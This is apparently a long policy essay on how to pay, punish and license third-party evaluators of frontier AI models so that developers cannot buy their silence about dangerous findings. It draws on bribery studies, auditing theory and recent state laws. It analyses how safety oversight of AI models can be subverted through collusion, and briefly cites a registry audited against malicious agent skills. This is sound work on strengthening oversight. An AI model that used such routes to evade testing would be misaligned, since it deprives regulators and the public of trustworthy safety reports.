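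The levy should also depend on revenue rather than the number of evaluations, because a charge per test would discourage testing. Developers shouldn't run the fund, since whoever controls the payments can threaten to withhold them. The SEC's fund is a rough precedent for pooling, though only violators pay into it. It held $318.5 million at the end of September 2025, about enough for two rewards of $150 million.

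A levy needs a law, and release testing in the US is still voluntary. Developers that agree to free testing in return for goodwill might not agree to fund rewards for evaluators who report problems with their models. But they would be paying for something they have publicly asked for. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, and a levy of 0.25% of revenue would cost little compared with most regulation.

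### Deposits and insurers

A regulator could instead ask the developer for a deposit before each release and pay it to the evaluator if the evaluator reports an adverse finding. This would be easier to collect than a fine because the regulator would already hold the money and wouldn't need to prove a violation. The deposit would have to be as large as a fine that goes entirely to the evaluator. At k = 0.5 it would equal the stake, which is $300 million for a month's delay or $5 billion for a cancelled flagship. Like a fine on the finding, it would also punish developers for submitting a model.

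The deposit works better if the developer loses it when a danger that the evaluation should have caught surfaces after release. In the earlier example, an outsider had a 20% chance of discovering the finding, and the stake was $150 million. The expected loss on a $750 million deposit would be $150 million, bringing the stake to zero, so the evaluator would need no reward. Anthropic could cover that deposit with less than 1% of its cash.

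The size of this deposit depends on the chance of discovery, however. If the chance were 2%, as it might be for a danger that only a pathogen specialist could recognise, the deposit would have to be $12 billion. The developer would also sometimes lose its deposit because an honest evaluator had missed something, which is unfair but gives the developer a reason to want thorough tests. Most evaluators have small reserves, which limits the deposits they could post themselves.

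Liability insurers could also fund the rewards. An insurer that pays only for rewards saves money when evaluators stay silent, but one that also covers the harm a model causes benefits from learning of a danger before release. If a hidden finding carries a 1% chance of a $5 billion claim, the insurer should be willing to pay up to $50 million to learn of it in time. That is close to the $60 million reward needed at k = 0.2, but only a third of the $150 million needed at k = 0.5. At a 3% chance, the insurer should be willing to pay the full $150 million. Insurers would first need to sell policies that cover $5 billion claims.

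### Suspicion of a well-paid finding

Any large reward for bad news gives the evaluator a reason to exaggerate, whoever funds the reward. Khalil and colleagues compare drunk driving with running a red light. A corrupt police officer can lose a drunk driver's blood sample but can't make a sober driver's test positive. For running a red light, the officer's word may be enough to convict, so a bounty for convictions would tempt the officer to accuse innocent drivers or threaten to accuse them.

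Others can check a jailbreak, much as they can retest a blood sample, but a claim that a model would substantially help an amateur depends more on the evaluator's word.

Their model also allows a less obvious form of extortion. A supervisor who can't forge evidence alone may be able to forge it with the help of the agent being inspected, as when an officer and a driver swap a blood sample. In model testing, the developer controls which version the evaluator sees and which logs it receives, so the developer and evaluator could together fabricate evidence of safety. To prevent this, the principal has to pay the supervisor more for an inconclusive report than for proof of good behaviour. The supervisor can then threaten to suppress genuine proof unless the agent pays.

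Since evaluators rarely have such proof, this would matter mainly under rules that block every release without it. Khalil and colleagues find that extortion is a more serious problem when the agent has more bargaining power over illegal payments. The agent then pays a smaller bribe, so the bribe deters bad behaviour less and the principal needs a larger reward. A frontier developer probably has most of the bargaining power over a thirty-person evaluator.

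Even uncommon exaggeration could do a lot of damage. In forty evaluations a year with a 5% finding rate, about two models have a serious problem and 38 don't. If the prospect of $150 million led evaluators to overstate one in twenty of the clean results, there would also be about two exaggerated findings a year. About half of all adverse reports would be wrong, and the fund would pay out about $600 million instead of $300 million.

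The developer would benefit from this confusion when a finding was true. Anthropic already disputed the significance of the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5. If those researchers had stood to collect $150 million, Anthropic could also have questioned their motives, and many people would have listened. Accounting rules forbid auditors to charge fees that depend on the audit's result for much the same reason. The SEC's experience suggests open rewards also attract many poor claims. About 12,000 of the 27,000 tips it received in fiscal 2025 came from two people.

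The obvious safeguard is to pay only after a second laboratory has reproduced the finding on the same version of the model. This might take a day for a jailbreak. Confirming that a model substantially helps amateurs might require a trial with human participants, which could take months, and the two laboratories could still disagree about what the result meant.

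## What happened when enforcers were paid more

The calculations so far assume that an evaluator who earns more by reporting a finding than by hiding it will report it. Economists have tested versions of this assumption with tax inspectors, police officers, hospital buyers and students. Their studies cover two kinds of pay that people often confuse, flat wages and rewards per finding. A flat wage, however high, can discourage bribes only if an inspector who gets caught loses the job. Laffont and Tirole's condition calls for a reward per finding.

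An experiment on property tax in Pakistan tests a reward per finding. The studies from Ghana and Buenos Aires test flat wages, and a laboratory experiment in Bonn varies the chance of being caught but not the official's pay.

### A share of the tax in Punjab

In Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, an owner owes ten times as much property tax on a house with tenants as on one the owner lives in. Tax staff record by hand which it is, so the owner can bribe the inspector to write down the wrong answer. The government, the inspector and the owner are in much the same position as the principal, the evaluator and the developer. The evidence is also fairly easy to verify, since anyone can measure a building, though finding out whether the people inside pay rent takes more work.

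In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) describe what happened when the provincial government gave some of these inspectors a share of the tax. A lottery among all 482 of the province's tax districts assigned 218 to performance pay over two years. The three-person team in each of these districts shared, on average, 30% of whatever it collected above a benchmark based on past revenue. Many staff at least doubled their salaries. To make the promise believable, the organisers first ran a year-long pilot in 11 districts, and they paid the bonuses every quarter.

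Tax revenue grew by about 41% over the two years in districts with performance pay and by about 28% in the others. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of the bonuses by 15% to 30%.

Bribes went up too. The economists' survey team asked owners what someone with a similar property would pay the tax office in bribes each year. The average answer was about 1,900 rupees ($19) in districts without performance pay, and performance pay raised it by about 600 rupees, or 32%. This estimate is rough. It is significant only at the 10% level, and owners were describing people like themselves, not reporting their own payments. There is stronger evidence from owners' answers that people paid bribes more often with performance pay.

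Nearly all the extra revenue came from a small number of properties, and the typical owner paid no more tax than before. Each team with performance pay added about 74 more properties to the tax register than other teams, or about 3% of the taxable properties in a district. The owners of newly assessed and reassessed properties paid much more tax and didn't report the higher bribes.

We would expect this if the reward was too small to stop most deals. For a reward paid out of a fine, the condition for stopping a deal was αG ≥ k(G + Δ). In Punjab the owner has only the tax at stake, so Δ is zero and the condition becomes α ≥ k. A team that earns 30% of the tax should refuse a bribe only if it gets less than 30 cents of value from each dollar the owner spends on the bribe. An inspector who could make the deal alone, and whose own share was only about 12%, had even less reason to refuse. Khan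 and colleagues' condition instead adds up the reward rate and the costs that cheating imposes on each side, but it has a similar threshold. A higher reward only raises the bribe until the threshold is crossed, and then the cheating stops.

An AI evaluator's reward could fail in the same way. With $300 million at stake and a k of 0.5, a $10 million reward would only raise the bribe needed to keep the evaluator silent from almost nothing to a little over $20 million.

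### What the inspectors already knew

The Punjab inspectors seem to have been deliberately hiding many of these properties. More than half of the supposedly new properties dated from before the experiment, and a third were more than five years old when it began. Inspectors on performance pay didn't report working longer hours. The reward apparently did what a collusion-proof reward is meant to do, by leading inspectors to reveal properties they had known about for years.

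The experiment also comes close to comparing the two kinds of pay directly, because it tested three versions. The first paid staff purely on revenue. The second adjusted that payment for accuracy and taxpayer satisfaction. The third was closer to a flat raise, with a fixed supplement that senior officials adjusted up or down after ranking the teams. Staff earned roughly similar amounts under all three. In the second year, current-year revenue was about 16% higher than in the control group under the first version, 8% higher under the second, and 4% higher under the third, though the 4% difference is too small to distinguish from zero.

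The statistical evidence that the versions differ is only moderate, but the pattern suggests that linking pay to results mattered more than the extra income. The weak result for the third version is also a bad sign for any scheme in which a committee decides how much an evaluator's finding is worth.

Khan and colleagues found little sign that inspectors invented tax liabilities to earn more. On average, reassessed properties ended up with about the tax value that the survey team calculated, and appeals came to at most 1.5% of annual revenue. This is some reassurance that rewards won't lead evaluators to exaggerate findings, but only for findings that others can check as easily as floor area.

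### Doubling police pay in Ghana

In July 2010 Ghana doubled police salaries, partly to stop officers from demanding bribes on the roads, but left other officials' pay unchanged. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2015), in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, studied the effect using truck drivers' logs of about 45,000 stops from 2006 to 2012. The logs came from more than 2,100 trips between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. They compared the police with Ghanaian customs officers and with officials in Burkina Faso.

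After their pay rose, the police spent 19% longer arguing for each bribe and took 25% to 28% more per stop, or about 25 cents on top of an average bribe of just under a dollar. They let 19% of trucks through without a bribe, up from 10%, but the total that drivers paid them still rose. *Do higher salaries reduce corruption?*, DRG Links' summary of the study, attributes the increase in the total to the police stopping more trucks.

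Theory would predict no effect on bribes from a flat raise unless officers risked losing their jobs, and it wouldn't predict an increase. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what officers felt they should earn. They credit the idea to an Accra taxi driver named Kofi, who told them the raise had made policemen "more important" people who needed an important person's income. The higher bribes fit this explanation but don't prove it.

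The study is seriously limited as evidence about paid silence because the organisers gave logs only to drivers whose papers were in order, roughly a third of the long-haul trucks on the road. Most of these drivers presumably had nothing to hide, so the police were extorting money from them. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) call this *harassment bribery* and distinguish it from *collusive bribery*, in which guilty people pay to escape a punishment they deserve. Paid silence is collusive bribery, and the logs can't show whether better-paid officers became less willing to overlook a truck that was breaking the law.

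### Wages and audits in Buenos Aires

The Buenos Aires study involves something more like collusion. The city's 33 public hospitals bought their own supplies, according to *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (2000), a report on corruption in the hospitals. A buyer could therefore overpay a supplier and take a cut at the public's expense.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies during a crackdown in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their old level. Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when buyers had most reason to expect an audit, but were associated with lower prices later, when auditing was at an intermediate level. This makes sense if a good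 salary deters only buyers who might get away with corruption but aren't sure they will.

Prices are an indirect measure of corruption, because buyers who know they are being watched may also bargain harder. But the result may help explain the outcome in Ghana, where Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang mention only anecdotal cases of officers losing their jobs over bribes. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief that draws on the hospital research, concludes that raising wages probably won't work where nobody is punished, and recommends combining raises with audits and prosecution.

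Other evidence on flat wages is mixed. *Money matters*, an article on public-sector pay, calls the link that existing research finds between wages and corruption surprisingly weak. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption*, a World Bank paper, cites some studies that link higher wages to less corruption and others that find no significant effect. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang cite laboratory and field experiments in which higher pay reduced corrupt behaviour, so their own result is something of an outlier.

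A study from India suggests that officials steal less when they have future income to protect, even if that income is illegal. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, studied a public employment scheme in which officials stole part of the money. When the legal wage for workers went up, officials could steal more, and they did, but the estimated increase was about 64% smaller than it would have been if they hadn't wanted to protect their future takings. An evaluator might similarly turn down one improper favour to keep a valuable relationship with a developer, but the same relationship gives the evaluator a reason to keep the developer happy.

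### A small chance of losing everything

Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, had 108 people, mostly students at the University of Bonn, play a game for real money. One player, the firm, could offer the other, the official, up to nine units of the game's currency. The official could accept or refuse, and then chose between two outcomes. The outcome the firm preferred gave the firm 20 more units and cost the official 6. The official received three times any amount accepted, because the designers assumed that money would mean more to an official than to a company. Each pair played 30 rounds. The instructions never mentioned bribes.

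In the terms used for evaluators, the stake was 20, k was 3 and the official's reward for refusing was 6, a tenth of the 60 needed. But the two players couldn't make a binding deal, so a purely selfish official would take the firm's money and still choose the outcome that paid the official more. A firm that expected this would offer nothing.

The players had no such trouble trusting each other. There were 18 pairs in each version of the game:

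| Version | Average offer | Official favoured the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 4.58 units | 65% of rounds |
| Each favour also costs the other players 48 units in total | 4.52 units | 65% of rounds |
| The same, plus a 0.3% chance per accepted bribe that both players lose everything | 2.93 units | 44% of rounds |

Secret deals can evidently survive without a contract if the same people keep meeting. This weakens the hope that an evaluator would place little value on a developer's unenforceable promises. Trust took about ten rounds to build and collapsed in the last few, when people had little left to gain from keeping it.

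Harming other people made no difference, which is discouraging. But the harm was only a few units taken from strangers in the same room, and nobody learned how much damage the others had done. People who chose their job because they worry about dangerous models might respond differently if the harm were a working recipe for a pathogen.

The risk of losing everything cut the average offer by about 35%. A pair that bribed in every round had only an 8.6% chance of being caught, and steady bribery could raise each player's earnings by at least a third, so bribery was still profitable on average. Players mostly underestimated their overall risk and still offered less, so the threat deterred them more than the odds alone would suggest. The experiment varied only the risk, so it doesn't show whether raising the official's reward from 6 would have worked as well.

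### From a one-dollar bribe to a model release

All these bribes were tiny compared with what a developer could offer. In Punjab, a typical year's bribes on one property came to about a tenth of an inspector's monthly salary, and in Ghana the average bribe was less than a dollar. If METR's staff split a $150 million reward equally, each person would get nearly 17 years' pay at $300,000 a year. Some people who would turn down a small bribe might accept a life-changing one.

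How often the two sides deal with each other also matters. A Punjab tax team covers between 2,000 and 10,000 properties and can treat bribes as routine. An evaluator may see a developer's flagship model only a few times a year, which leaves less time to build the trust that the Bonn students took ten rounds to build. But evaluators and developers also exchange computing time, early access and invitations between releases, which could build trust just as well.

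The tax inspectors and police officers in the field studies worked where bribery was common. If dishonesty is much rarer among AI evaluators, even a large study might find that a reward had no effect.

The Punjab result probably transfers best, because the condition depends on the reward as a share of the stake, not on the size of either. A reward worth 3% of the stake should fail whether the stake is $40 or $300 million. But k may be quite different for a cash bribe than for a consulting contract. The rise in bribes in Ghana is the least relevant, since it came from officers extorting drivers who had done nothing wrong.

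### How to test AI evaluators

None of these studies involved AI evaluators. Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, who are a closer match to AI evaluators. Changing the auditors' incentives made their reports more honest.

In the Punjab experiment, the survey team measured the buildings itself, so the economists knew what the inspectors should have reported. A good study could do the same with AI by planting dangerous behaviours in some models, leaving others clean, and hiring evaluators to test them all. Some evaluators would get the normal fee, some a higher flat fee, and some the normal fee plus a reward for each planted behaviour they reported. If the last two groups cost the same on average, any difference between them would come from the reward rather than the extra income. Reports of dangers in the clean models would show how much the reward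 encouraged exaggeration.

This would measure how hard evaluators search and how often they exaggerate, but not whether they would hide findings in return for a bribe. To test that, another participant could play the developer, as in Bonn. The developer would earn money from a clean report and could offer the evaluator something in return, perhaps paid work in a later round instead of cash. The researchers would set the stake, and they could set k by deciding how much of each offer reached the evaluator. They could then test rewards of half kΔ and twice kΔ. If the theory is right, many evaluators would hide findings at the lower reward and hardly any would at the higher one.

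The participants should be professional evaluators, because the main uncertainty is whether people who chose this work behave like students. Finding enough of them would be difficult in such a small field. The Bonn experiment needed 18 pairs per version to detect a drop from 65% to 44%, and a smaller effect would need more. Professionals who knew their honesty was being studied would probably also act more honestly than usual.

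A regulator could also learn from real evaluations by randomly selecting some reports that found no problems and paying a second team to test the same models for longer. A single missed problem wouldn't prove that the first team had hidden anything. But if evaluators who had other business with the developer missed problems much more often than equally skilled evaluators who didn't, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that the business relationship was affecting the reports.

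## Detection, liability, licences and reputation

In the Bonn game, a small risk of losing everything reduced bribes even though the officials' pay stayed the same. Governments find punishment easier to defend than a $150 million bonus, since it costs taxpayers little and is aimed at people who did something wrong. How well punishment could work depends on the chance of getting caught.

### Adding the chance of discovery

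Let q be the probability that someone later detects the paid silence. If that happens, the evaluator suffers a loss L, which might be a fine, a career or the whole organisation. The developer loses the release and pays a penalty F.

An evaluator that stays silent gives up the reward R and can expect to lose qL, so it wants a side payment worth at least R + qL. The developer keeps its stake with probability 1 − q and pays the penalty with probability q. Silence is therefore worth (1 − q)Δ − qF to the developer, and a fraction k of whatever it spends reaches the evaluator. The deal fails when:

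R + qL ≥ k[(1 − q)Δ − qF]

If nobody ever discovers anything, q is zero and the condition reduces to the old one, R ≥ kΔ. The stake here is the full cost of an adverse report, because the factor 1 − q already accounts for the chance that the danger becomes known. The factor k should now exclude the legal risk of a bribe, which Laffont and Tirole counted among the reasons for waste, because otherwise the formula would count that risk twice.

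Setting R to zero gives the detection probability that would make rewards unnecessary:

q = kΔ / (L + k(Δ + F))

Suppose k is 0.5, the evaluator would lose $20 million (more than twice METR's 2025 budget), and the developer would pay $1 billion. For a month's delay, with a stake of $300 million, the fraction is $150 million over $670 million, so q has to be about 22%. For a cancelled flagship, with a stake of $5 billion, q has to be about 83%.

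Even a lower chance of discovery reduces the reward needed. At a 10% chance, that reward falls from $150 million to $83 million for the $300 million stake, but only from $2.5 billion to about $2.2 billion for the $5 billion stake.

### Fixed penalties wear thin

A fixed penalty has the same weakness as a fixed reward. It looks large next to a small stake and shrinks in comparison as models become more valuable. A penalty that grows with the stake keeps its force:

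| Stake | Detection needed if F is $1 billion | Detection needed if F is twice the stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9% | 29% |
| $300 million | 22% | 32% |
| $1 billion | 49% | 33% |
| $5 billion | 83% | 33% |

For the largest stake, the second column means a penalty of $10 billion, nearly five times the maximum EU fine for a developer with $70 billion in revenue. If the penalty were only $3 million, the maximum in New York's law, detection would need to reach 87% for the $300 million stake and 99% for the $5 billion one. Real penalties could be much larger than the fine, because investors might sue and customers might leave.

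The evaluator's loss hardly affects these figures. If the evaluator lost nothing, the 22% would become 23% and the 83% would not change. Threatening to bankrupt a small non-profit barely deters it when the developer could offer it many times what it owns. With a 5% chance of discovery and the same $1 billion penalty, the evaluator would refuse the deal only if it stood to lose at least $2.35 billion at the smaller stake, or $47 billion at the larger one.

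The formula also understates the detection probability needed, because it assumes that a developer that gets caught keeps nothing. Three months of flagship sales would already have earned the developer about half of the $5 billion. Even if it were certain to be caught after that, it would be $1.5 billion ahead after paying the penalty, so no detection probability would be high enough to deter it.

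### What money can't make good

Larger stakes would stop weakening the penalty if the evaluator risked prison or the end of their career, since money couldn't replace what they would lose. People get less use out of money the more they have. A first million might pay for a house and some security, while a hundredth changes very little.

Suppose a tester has $1 million and values each doubling of her wealth equally, the textbook assumption used earlier for an organisation. A side payment of $150 million would multiply her wealth by 151, or a little over seven doublings. A payment of $2.5 billion would give her a little over eleven. The developer would have to spend nearly 17 times as much to make the offer about 56% more tempting. If prison were as bad for her as seeing her $1 million shrink to one dollar, about twenty halvings, and she also forfeited the payment, she would refuse the $150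 million when the chance of prison was above 27%, and the $2.5 billion when it was above 36%. With fixed money penalties, the same increase in the stake raised the required chance from 22% to 83%.

The twenty halvings are a guess, and a much smaller threat would deter some people. If someone thinks that no sum could make up for prison, a high enough probability of detection deters them from taking any bribe, however large the stake.

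Organisations are harder to deter this way. They can't go to prison, and they have uses for money long after an individual would run out of them, such as hiring, computing power and grants to other groups. The worst that can happen to an organisation is closure, and its staff can then find other jobs, possibly at the developer. An individual who would give the money to a cause also has uses for very large sums, and many people in the field care a great deal about causes.

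The punishment therefore has to reach people by name. That applies to the developer's executives too, who would serve the whole sentence themselves.

### Prison for a false report

US federal law already provides part of this threat. Under section 1001 of the criminal code, a person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to the federal government can go to prison for up to five years. An evaluator that told CAISI its tests had found nothing while it held transcripts showing otherwise would run that risk. But an evaluator that reports only to the developer, as many do, makes no statement to the government.

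Prosecutors would also have to prove that the evaluator knew the report was misleading. Omissions are harder to prosecute than lies, so regulators could require the lead tester to sign a statement that the report includes every serious finding. If the report left one out, the tester would have signed a false statement.

Prosecuting testers is safe only where there is hard evidence. If a tester could face prison for misjudging how much a model helps an amateur, careful people would leave the field, and those who stayed would call every model dangerous.

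### Suing an evaluator that owns little

Civil liability would let people harmed by a model sue the evaluator that hid the danger. Its main weakness is limited liability. If a hidden capability causes $5 billion of damage and the evaluator has only $20 million, the victims recover 0.4% of their losses. The evaluator would lose the same $20 million in a disaster a hundred times smaller.

Requiring evaluators to carry insurance would help victims of honest mistakes. But insurers normally refuse to cover deliberate fraud, so insurance wouldn't increase a corrupt evaluator's punishment.

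Lawsuits also threaten honest evaluators. After a disaster, a court has to decide whether the tester hid the problem or missed it, and it will sometimes get this wrong. A non-profit that could lose everything over one missed jailbreak might decide not to test the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditing that follows established practice, and they warn against creating a gap in liability.

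### Licences and well-paid posts

If the law let only licensed evaluators do certain work, losing the licence would cost an evaluator all its future income from that work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They model this on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies.

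A licence is worth only as much as the income it brings in, and there is so little money in AI evaluation that losing a licence is a weak threat. If licensed evaluators were scarce, they could charge more and would have more to lose. But a regulator with only three competent biology testers would hesitate to ban one of them.

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere and dismissing anyone caught taking bribes. A corrupt enforcer then risks losing the extra income for the rest of a career. Since somebody about to retire has little future pay to lose, Becker and Stigler added a pension that only honest enforcers would collect. They also suggested charging recruits an entrance fee, so that the extra pay wouldn't be a gift from taxpayers. AI evaluators would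 struggle to pay that fee for the same reason that METR couldn't afford a deposit.

The extra pay would have to be very large. With a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 billion penalty for the developer and a $300 million stake, the evaluator would need to have about $850 million at risk. Split among thirty staff over twenty-year careers, that is roughly $1.4 million a year each on top of normal pay. With the $5 billion stake, it would be about $37 million a year each.

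Extra pay protects against bribery only if the regulator decides whether an evaluator loses the job. If the developer can end the contract, the extra pay gives the evaluator a reason to please the developer.

### Other clients, and Arthur Andersen

Evaluators also have a reputation to lose. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that large audit firms should be more honest for this reason. An auditor earns extra income from each existing client because changing auditors is expensive. If it hides a problem for one client, it risks losing some of its income from all the others, so an auditor with more clients has less reason to do it.

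Arthur Andersen should have been safe by this reasoning. Enron paid it $52 million in a year for auditing and consulting, less than 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. Pleasing Enron was a bad bet if it carried more than about a one-in-180 chance of destroying the firm.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and by the end of August the firm had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

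Andersen's size did not protect it, partly because the firm did not act as a single decision-maker. The partners who ran the Enron account in Houston depended on it for much more than 0.6% of their income. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. After Enron complained about a partner who had objected to its accounting, Andersen removed that partner from the account.

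The firm may also have expected a mild punishment. In June 2001 the SEC had fined it $7 million, less than a thousandth of the firm's annual revenue, over its audits of another client, Waste Management. Nobody there had seen a regulator or a jury put a firm of that size out of business.

The Andersen case is limited evidence, because no court found that the firm sold its silence, and the fees may have biased the partners' judgement without any bargain. We also do not hear about the large firms that refused a client because they had too much to lose. But the case shows that a reputation worth billions can fail to deter people who are each responsible for only one account.

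AI evaluators have much less of this protection. Apollo says it tests for every major lab, but there are only a handful of those. METR takes no fees from developers, so it would risk losing donors instead, and their recent commitments come to less than half of what a developer could deliver to avoid a month's delay. Anthropic's embedded evaluator, Accenture, which was Arthur Andersen's consulting arm until 2000, fits DeAngelo's argument much better because it has a vast number of other clients.

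### Carrots and sticks for auditors

Enron's complaint about the partner resembles the mechanism in an economic model of auditing from Acemoglu's *Monitoring and Collusion* (1994). Acemoglu asked why auditors are usually paid a flat fee and face the threat of lawsuits, when in theory they should get a bonus for reporting bad news.

He began with an auditor who checks a manager's reports for shareholders, and allowed the manager to offer her a binding bribe. In this version, bonuses mostly work better than liability. If the auditor can invent bad news as well as hide it, the threat of lawsuits makes shareholders worse off, because courts will sometimes fine her for problems she honestly missed and she dislikes risk, so she demands higher pay. If she can only hide bad news, moderate liability helps but heavy liability does harm.

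Acemoglu then analysed a case without bribes. The auditor still earns more from this client than she could elsewhere, and the manager can fire her. Auditors also do other work for the company and sometimes fail at it, so shareholders can't tell whether the manager fired her for incompetence or for honesty. The auditor therefore keeps quiet about problems that she can't prove, even though she and the manager have made no deal.

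In this version, a flat fee with the threat of punishment often beats a bonus, because the auditor already earns more than she needs to stay in the job. A bonus would add to that surplus at the shareholders' expense, whereas a fine reduces it. Shareholders may even prefer to let some problems stay hidden, because the bonus needed to get the auditor to reveal them costs too much.

This describes frontier testing fairly well. The developer chooses the evaluator and can stop inviting one for innocent reasons, such as a tight schedule. But the auditor stays silent about soft evidence, such as an opinion on how much a model would help an amateur. In Acemoglu's model, an auditor with proof doesn't hide it for fear of being fired, because the manager gains nothing by firing her once she has shown it. Jailbreak transcripts would count as proof.

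His remedy carries over less well, because the model assumes that the auditor can pay any fine a court imposes, and METR could not. His other conclusions don't depend on the auditor's wealth. Hiding problems is harder when auditors face more competition, do no other work for the client, and answer to somebody other than the manager. Whether problems stay hidden also depends on what other auditors do. If the manager must hire a replacement before the shareholders decide, and everyone expects the replacement to be honest, the manager gains nothing by firing the first auditor.

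### Confiscating the auditor's deposit

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies confiscation to a different part of AI. It proposes a registry for *skills*, packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load to do particular jobs. Some skills are malicious, so at least five auditors vote on each one before it enters the registry. Auditors put down deposits. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it lose up to twice the basic reward. If a later review proves that an approved skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it lose money, and the person who reported the skill gets 30% of that money.

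Shen and colleagues calculate that honest voting is the only stable outcome of a single round, even if developers can offer bribes. In a simulation of 600 rounds, honest auditors nearly doubled their starting balance, while auditors who voted wrongly most of the time lost everything.

But the calculation assumes that the bribe is smaller than the reward, and therefore smaller than the penalty. It also assumes that the other nineteen auditors vote honestly, so bribing one auditor can't get a malicious skill approved. A developer with $300 million at stake would offer far more than the reward. If it bribed three of five equally trusted auditors, they would be the majority, and the scheme would pay them for their votes and penalise the two honest ones, at least until somebody forced a second review.

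The scheme might work well for skills that earn their makers very little. For a frontier model, a regulator would have to set deposits in proportion to the stake, and few evaluators could afford them.

### What US law asks of an auditor

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor's report must list conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

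The penalties in the Act apply to developers. It forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk but sets no punishment for an auditor who signs a false report. Its whistleblower protection covers developers' safety staff but not the auditor's employees. Developers may also restrict note-taking and copying to protect their secrets, which could leave less evidence of what an auditor saw. The audit checks whether a developer complies with the Act, including by following its own published safety framework, so it would usually not cover an evaluator testing a new model before release.

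The law may also make evaluators harder to replace. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the requirements will significantly limit the pool of qualified auditors at first, because safety researchers often lack audit experience and financial auditors often lack knowledge of AI.

California goes further in regulating auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law, auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law must register from 2029. They must keep their supporting documents for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who report a violation to the Attorney General. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the violation, and the state can refer it for prosecution.

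AB 1405 also forbids individual auditors to seek or accept a job with the developer while they are working on its audit. An earlier version banned them from accepting one for twelve months afterwards. Under the final version, a tester could start work at the developer a week after signing a clean report, which leaves open one of the easiest ways to reward silence. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York required independent audits of frontier developers as of July, so few audits of frontier models may fall under AB 1405's registration rules at first.

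A second California bill, SB 813, would create a commission to write standards for AI audits. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration, which would give the state something close to a licence it could revoke.

The federal government has only a promise from developers. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Under the accord, a dishonest auditor would lose only what the developers and the public chose to take away.

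### How anyone would find out

All these sanctions depend on q, which legislators can't set by law. A danger can also come to light without anyone learning that an evaluator hid it. If a customer finds a jailbreak after release, the developer can lose the model, but the evaluator can say that its testers missed the jailbreak. Punishing the evaluator requires proof that it knew.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger surfaces, and that in a quarter of those cases investigators can prove the evaluator was paid to stay silent. The developer then has a 20% chance of losing the release but only a 5% chance of paying the $1 billion penalty, and the evaluator has a 5% chance of losing its $20 million. At a stake of $300 million, the reward would still have to be about $94 million.

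The transcripts would be the best proof, but both parties to the deal have a reason to delete them. California's ten-year rule makes deletion an offence in itself for the audits it covers. Investigators could also look at what the evaluator received afterwards, such as a large contract or a senior job. Such a reward would be stronger evidence of collusion if the evaluator's clean report later turned out to be wrong. A second evaluator who tested the same model could expose the omission much sooner.

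After a disaster there are investigators with legal powers, but by then the public has been harmed. Shareholders who sue a listed company such as Anthropic can also force it to hand over documents.

Detection would most likely come from insiders. If six testers know about a finding, as in a team the size of Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, and each has an independent 4% chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one talks is about 22%, which is the detection probability needed for the $300 million stake. For the $5 billion stake, each would need a 26% chance of talking. If only two people know, each would need a 12% chance even for the smaller stake, so a developer would prefer to collude with a lead tester who sees the results before the rest of the team.

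The six chances wouldn't be independent, because colleagues share loyalties and might share the money. But testers who worry about dangerous models may be more likely than most people to talk, if they know whom to tell and expect to keep their careers.

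## Making the side deal harder to strike

The side deals considered so far are between one developer and one evaluator, each of which knows roughly what silence is worth to the other. A regulator can prevent such a deal without outbidding the developer. It can send more evaluators, hide what they earn, choose them itself, or give people who know the secret a reason to talk. These measures affect different terms in the condition R + qL ≥ k[(1 − q)Δ − qF], and some have a much larger effect than others.

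### Buying five evaluators instead of one

If five evaluators hold the same transcripts, the developer has to silence all five, because a single report costs it the release. Outbidding a reward of R takes R/k per evaluator, so with n evaluators the deal fails when nR/k is at least Δ:

R ≥ kΔ/n

If a month's delay puts $300 million at stake and k is 0.5, each of five evaluators needs a reward of $30 million instead of $150 million. If a flagship release is cancelled, each needs $500 million instead of $2.5 billion.

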